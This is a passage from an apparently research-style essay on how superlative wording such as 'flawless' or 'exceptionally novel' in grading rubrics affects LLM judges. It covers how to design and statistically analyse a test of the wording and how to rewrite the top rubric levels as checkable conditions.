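Human reviewers apply a much lower standard for a 7 than AgentReview's prompt does. On the 2024 NeurIPS form, a technically solid paper with high impact on one sub-area of AI can earn that score, and 31% of the reviews counted for that year gave a 7 or more. If AgentReview's models follow the prompt and reserve a 7 for exceptional originality, they will give fewer high scores than people even if they judge originality perfectly. That difference would come from the higher threshold set in the prompt rather than from wording bias.

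The NeurIPS forms grade originality on a scale from "poor" to "excellent", without superlatives. The 2024 form included it in a score for "contribution", and the 2025 form scored it separately. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), which tests machine reviewers under ten sets of instructions, also uses a combined score, for novelty and significance. A judge can give a highly original paper a low combined score because its results matter little, which would hide how the judge interpreted the standard for novelty.

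NeurIPS (2026) sets different standards for different types of paper. A submission that presents an ambitious new concept must contain "highly novel ideas" that change how researchers approach problems or methods. For most other papers, new insights from evaluating existing methods can count as originality. Reviewers must still use judgement, but these guidelines describe the kind of contribution to look for, while "exceptionally" indicates only the degree of novelty.

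Automated judges may also give novelty less weight than people do. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers in which human reviewers prioritised novelty and clarity, while language models emphasised empirical rigour. If novelty barely affects a judge's overall score, putting "exceptionally novel" in the top level could have little effect, or it could have a large one by drawing attention to a quality the judge would otherwise neglect.

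### Identical wording on two sets of conversations

Comparing rubrics can't isolate the effect of a superlative, because the label, the task and the items all differ. NeurIPS reviewers gave a 9 or a 10 in 0.6% of reviews, while 42% of answers in LFQA have the label "entirely accurate". Few papers are groundbreaking, but many answers to everyday questions are correct, so the rates would probably differ even if both rubrics used the same adjective.

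The same wording can also produce different results on different data. Rao and Callison-Burch had judges rate how engaging chatbot replies were in two collections of conversations, using the same three-level rubric for both. Its top level was for a reply that "is very interesting or presents an interesting fact". In PersonaChat, where the conversations involve invented personal profiles, Jev and the three language models scored replies 0.7 to 1.0 levels below the human labels. In Topical-Chat, where the replies draw on supplied facts, their scores were at most 0.3 levels below. The human raters had given the top level in 59% of their PersonaChat ratings and 35% of their Topical-Chat ratings.

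The descriptions were identical, so the difference must come from the replies, the raters or the way the ratings were organised. If the PersonaChat rubric had said "exceptionally interesting" and the Topical-Chat rubric "interesting", the same figures would have looked like strong evidence that the superlative made the judges harsher.

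## Testing a rubric for superlative effects and rewriting it

A few hundred essays are enough to test whether "flawless" distorts a judge's scores. The judge scores the same essays under rubrics that differ only in how they describe the top level, and human graders also score the essays to establish what each one deserved.

### Versions of the top level

A narrow criterion, such as accuracy of language, is the best place to start, because "flawless" then has a fairly definite meaning. Levels 1 to 4 have the same wording in every version of the rubric. Level 5 is "flawless" in the first version, "excellent, with at most minor faults" in the second, and "no errors of spelling, grammar or punctuation" in the third, where the judge counts errors. Level 4 needs a neutral description, such as "good, with some faults", because if it allowed "only minor errors", a judge might take even "excellent"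 at level 5 to mean faultless.

The experiment also needs a control for the effect of editing the rubric at all. Han and Kim (2026) used one in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had a language model clarify the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most, and for comparison had it edit an equal number of other clauses in the same way. In a test of "flawless", the control could be the "excellent" rubric with a harmless rewording of level 3.

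Human graders should count the errors in each essay instead of scoring it. Once the experimenter decides how many errors are still "minor", the count determines the correct score under every version of the rubric. Existing human scores are less useful because they depend on the rubric the graders used.

Under each version, each judge scores every essay twice in each of the same three level orders. Runs of the versions alternate, so that an unannounced update to the model can't affect one version more than another. The repeated runs measure how much a judge's scores vary on an identical prompt. On news summaries, Han and Kim found that two identical runs gave different scores 2% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25% of the time for GPT-6 Luna. Scores on narrow yes/no criteria can vary much less. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five runs of one judge on 30 answers agreed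 almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.983.

With 400 essays, four versions, six runs and four judges from different developers, the experiment takes 38,400 requests. Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 requests, mostly on short texts. At that rate the experiment would cost about $70, though long essays would cost more.

### Reading the pattern

In the earlier example, 10% of the essays are faultless and another 20% are excellent with minor faults. The table shows what different top-score rates would mean.

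| "Excellent" | "Flawless" | Counting version | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% | threshold shift: the judge takes "flawless" to mean "no errors" |
| 30% | 4% | 10% | threshold shift plus wording bias: "flawless" is harsher than the standard it sets |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | "flawless" has no effect: the judge reads it as general praise |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | the judge ignores the description of the top level or misses the errors |

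Equal rates of 5s don't by themselves show a pure threshold shift, because the 5s could be going to different essays. In a pure shift, only essays with minor errors should drop, and only from 5 to 4. Wording bias is also present if essays fall from 3 to 2 under "flawless" but not under the counting version.

Planting a fault in an essay makes the interpretation more secure. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how to grade open-text answers in law, recommends testing a judge on variants of one answer, with the permitted change in score fixed in advance. Here, the experimenter would add a single typing error to a copy of a faultless essay. Under "flawless" and the counting version, only the copy should score below 5. Under "excellent", both essays should score 5. A judge that still gives the copy a 5 under the counting version has probably missed the error, so its scores can't show how it interprets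 "flawless".

### Forty losses and twelve gains

Suppose a judge scores 400 essays once under "excellent" and once under "flawless". Under "flawless", 40 essays lose the top score and 12 gain it. The net loss is 28 essays, or 7 percentage points. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes/no results, uses only the 52 essays that changed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-12)^2}{40+12} = \frac{784}{52} = 15.1$$

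If the wording made no difference, each of the 52 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The expected number of losses would be 26, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so the observed 40 is nearly four standard deviations above that. An imbalance this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 10,000 experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the net fall runs from 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

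Repeat noise can easily produce 52 changes, but not such a lopsided split. If an essay gets a 5 on 60% of runs, two runs of an identical prompt have a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of giving a 5 and then a lower score, and the same chance of giving a lower score and then a 5. These two probabilities are equal for any essay, however noisy the judge, as long as only chance differs between the runs.

Noise makes a real effect harder to detect. If it added 20 losses and 20 gains, the net fall would still be 28 essays, but the test statistic would drop from 15.1 to 784/92, or 8.5. With about 52 changes, 400 essays give an 80% chance of detecting a net fall of 5 percentage points. Detecting a smaller effect requires more essays or a less noisy measure.

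An essay's six runs under each version don't count as six separate essays in McNemar's test. A better method is to calculate the share of 5s each essay gets across its six runs under each version, take the difference and average it over the essays. Resampling whole essays then gives the margin of error. The same calculation for the control edit shows how much of the 7 points an ordinary rewording could explain.

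None of this shows which wording is better. The test statistic would be 15.1 whether all 40 essays that lost their 5 contained errors or none did. Suppose the human graders find errors in 30 of those 40 and in 9 of the 12 that gained a 5. If the standard is "no errors", then 33 of the changes are correct (30 losses and 3 gains) and 19 are mistakes (10 losses and 9 gains). The judge is therefore right about 14 more essays with "flawless" in the rubric, or 3.5% of the total. If the school wants to give a 5 to essays with one or two slips, many of the 30 losses counted as correct become mistakes.

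Agreement between judges can't replace human grades as a test of a rewritten rubric. When Han and Kim clarified the contested clauses of a rubric for news summaries, the five judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement. Editing the other clauses produced almost none of this gain. But the judges' agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change (−0.007, with a margin of about 0.03 either way). Han and Kim point out that a procedure that doesn't use human labels can't identify which reading of a clause the human graders had in mind. Clarifying "flawless" could likewise make the judges agree on a reading that the rubric's author didn't intend.

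### Concrete examples and machine-written detail

No study cited here replaced a superlative with a checkable condition and then compared the scores with human grades. Several made rubrics more concrete in other ways, with mixed results.

Adding short expert-written examples to criteria seems to help a little. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of 2,593 expert-written criteria for AI research reports, compared criteria with and without a few bracketed examples, such as the name of a relevant policy. The examples raised agreement between the judge and humans on yes/no verdicts by 0.01 to 0.03, measured by macro F1, which is 1 when they always match. When a language model instead expanded the criteria with qualifiers and further examples, agreement fell by about 0.2, which the paper attributes to drift in meaning and emphasis.

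Rubrics written entirely by a language model can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a case in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for automated judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested adding examples to a rubric for student essays. They added context and three scored essays (one strong, one middling and one weak), and had GPT-4o judge each criterion in a separate request. Its agreement with human scores rose on every criterion. The largest rise was for word choice on one set of essays, where the rank correlation went from .44 to .55. Llama 3.1 70B benefited from the separate requests, but adding the context and examples then lowered its agreement on word choice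 for the same set from .55 to .51. Because several things changed together, GPT-4o's gain may owe more to the sample essays than to any description.

### Fewer levels

Automated judges usually match human verdicts better with yes/no labels than with finer ones, which seems to favour checkable conditions. In *ResearchRubrics*, macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. *DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark for research reports, also found better agreement with yes/no labels for all three of its judges.

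Much of this gain comes from merging labels. In both studies the judges chose among "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", and the researchers then merged the last two. Suppose a judge and a human agree on 60 of 100 criteria, and on another 20 one chose "partially satisfied" and the other "not satisfied". Merging those two labels raises agreement from 60% to 80%, even though the original ratings haven't changed. Neither comparison shows that asking a yes/no question makes a judge more accurate.

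In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade short science answers with two, three or five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. But the five labels included categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", which describe kinds of answer rather than levels of quality.

Nagl concludes in a review that machine-written elaborations and finer label schemes lower agreement with human graders. Nagl cites *ResearchRubrics* for both claims and Deng and colleagues for the one about label schemes, so the review adds no independent evidence for either.

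### One plain rubric against more elaborate methods

The strongest evidence against elaborate rubrics comes from *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND that compared five grading methods on four collections of expert-scored texts. The simplest method put the instructions and a description of every score into a single prompt. In the decomposition method, OpenAI's o4-mini broke the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm tuned their weights on synthetic examples. Other methods used a language model to rewrite the rubric in more detail, or software to optimise the prompt.

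The report's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this is relative to weaker baseline judges, not the other methods. Comparing the methods within each model is more useful here. On 235 school essays, decomposition gave a larger error than the single rubric for all five models, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 (13.6% of the scale against 13.4%). For GPT-4o, the errors were 15.5% and 11.9%. Automatic optimisation did even worse for four of the models, with errors of 20% to 33%. The detailed rewrite made little difference on essays, except for GPT-4o mini, where the error rose from 12.9% to 15.2%.

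These results are stronger evidence against machine-made structure than against checkable conditions. For 48 biology answers, experts had written a list of required points for each question. Checking these points one at a time reduced the error for three of the five judge models, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 26.3% to 15.5%), and slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. The plain rubric also described every score, so it wasn't vague.

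### When detailed levels are redundant

Detailed level descriptions may matter little when the judge has a correct answer to compare against. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two models grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. For 12 questions, Lin then removed the criteria and levels but kept any official answer. Agreement between the judges barely changed (0.880 before and 0.888 after, where 1 means they are interchangeable), and scores rose by only 1.6% of full marks. When Lin removed the official answers as well, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4%.

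Strict and lenient personas also made little difference to judges that could see the correct answer. But essays and research papers, whose rubrics use superlatives most often, have no answer key. Lin's judges barely distinguished between essays in any condition, even with a 26-level rubric. All the essays came from competent language models and no human graded them, so they may have been about equally good.

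Results differ for law exams, which allow several defensible solutions. Nagl describes a study of German exams in which GPT-5 came closer to the human graders with the grading scheme than with a sample solution, and closest with both. The same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the graders. On four American law finals, GPT-5's correlation with the professor's grades was .78 to .93 with the professor's rubric and .66 to .80 with a bare prompt. The rubric apparently helped by supplying the professor's knowledge of what a good answer contains. Scoring each element of the rubric separately did not improve the correlation.

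A superlative contains no information about the task, so the evidence favours replacing it with a short condition written by someone who knows the task, and checking the resulting scores against human grades. There is little evidence for having a language model expand "flawless" into a page of subcriteria.

### Rewriting "flawless"

For accuracy of language, the top levels could read as follows.

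| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "flawless" | no errors of spelling, grammar or punctuation |
| 4 | "very good" | one to three errors, none of which obscures the meaning of a sentence |
| 3 | "good" | four to eight errors, or one that obscures the meaning of a sentence |

The judge must quote every error it counts, and a program can check that each quotation occurs in the essay, as RULERS does with its evidence. This check catches errors quoted from text that isn't in the essay, but not correct text that the judge wrongly calls a mistake, such as a correctly placed comma. If the rubric's author never meant "flawless" literally, they can change the requirement for a 5 to "at most two errors". The author should make that decision rather than the judge, because it sets the standard.

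Counting errors also penalises longer texts. A student who averages one error per 500 words has a 55% chance of writing 300 words without an error but only a 17% chance of writing 900. "Flawless" has the same problem when a judge reads it literally. If the rubric counts errors, its author can correct for length by setting a limit per 500 words.

For a whole essay, "flawless" covers more than language, so the rewritten rubric could add conditions, for example that no factual claim contradicts the supplied sources and that the essay gives a reason for every conclusion. It would still miss any fault that nobody listed. Nagl cites a Polish study in which an automated judge, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three draft judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100, although the examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A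 final condition, "no other serious fault that you can quote and explain", restores some of the breadth of "flawless" but makes the scores somewhat less consistent.

### Rewriting "exceptionally novel"

To give the judge the knowledge of earlier work that it may lack, one could supply summaries of the ten most similar earlier papers and describe the top levels in relation to them:

| Level | Description |
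|---|---|
| 5 | The central method, result or question appears in none of the supplied papers, and changing only the data or setting of one of them would not produce it. |
| 4 | The paper combines or extends methods from the supplied papers in a way that none of them does. |
| 3 | The paper applies a method from the supplied papers, essentially unchanged, to new data or a new setting. |

The judge must also name the closest earlier paper and state the difference. Another reader can check that statement, but not a bare verdict of "exceptionally novel".

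The loss is much greater than with "flawless", because these descriptions capture whether an idea is new, not how far it departs from what people in the field expected. A paper that measures something pointless for the first time could get a 5, while one that joins two familiar ideas and changes the field would get a 4. The score also depends on which ten papers are used, because an idea missing from all of them may still be decades old.

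The new descriptions also lose the rarity that "exceptionally" implies. The rubric could restore it by stating an expected share, such as one paper in 20, or the judge could compare each submission with papers that experts have already rated for novelty. Comparison has some support from an experiment reported by Nagl, in which practising lawyers assessed legal answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices had a correlation of .91 with the intended order, compared with .15 for their rubric scores. But the three levels differed in every respect, so the answers were easier to compare than papers that are original in one way and conventional in another.

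A compromise is to reserve a small part of the score for overall judgement. For law exams, Nagl suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points and awarding them only with a written reason. A rubric for papers could likewise use the checkable descriptions up to level 4 and require a reasoned argument for a 5.

Any of these versions is harder to test than "flawless", because counting errors doesn't give the correct score. Separate groups of experts would have to grade the same papers under the old and new wording, and each group would need enough experts to show how much its members disagree.
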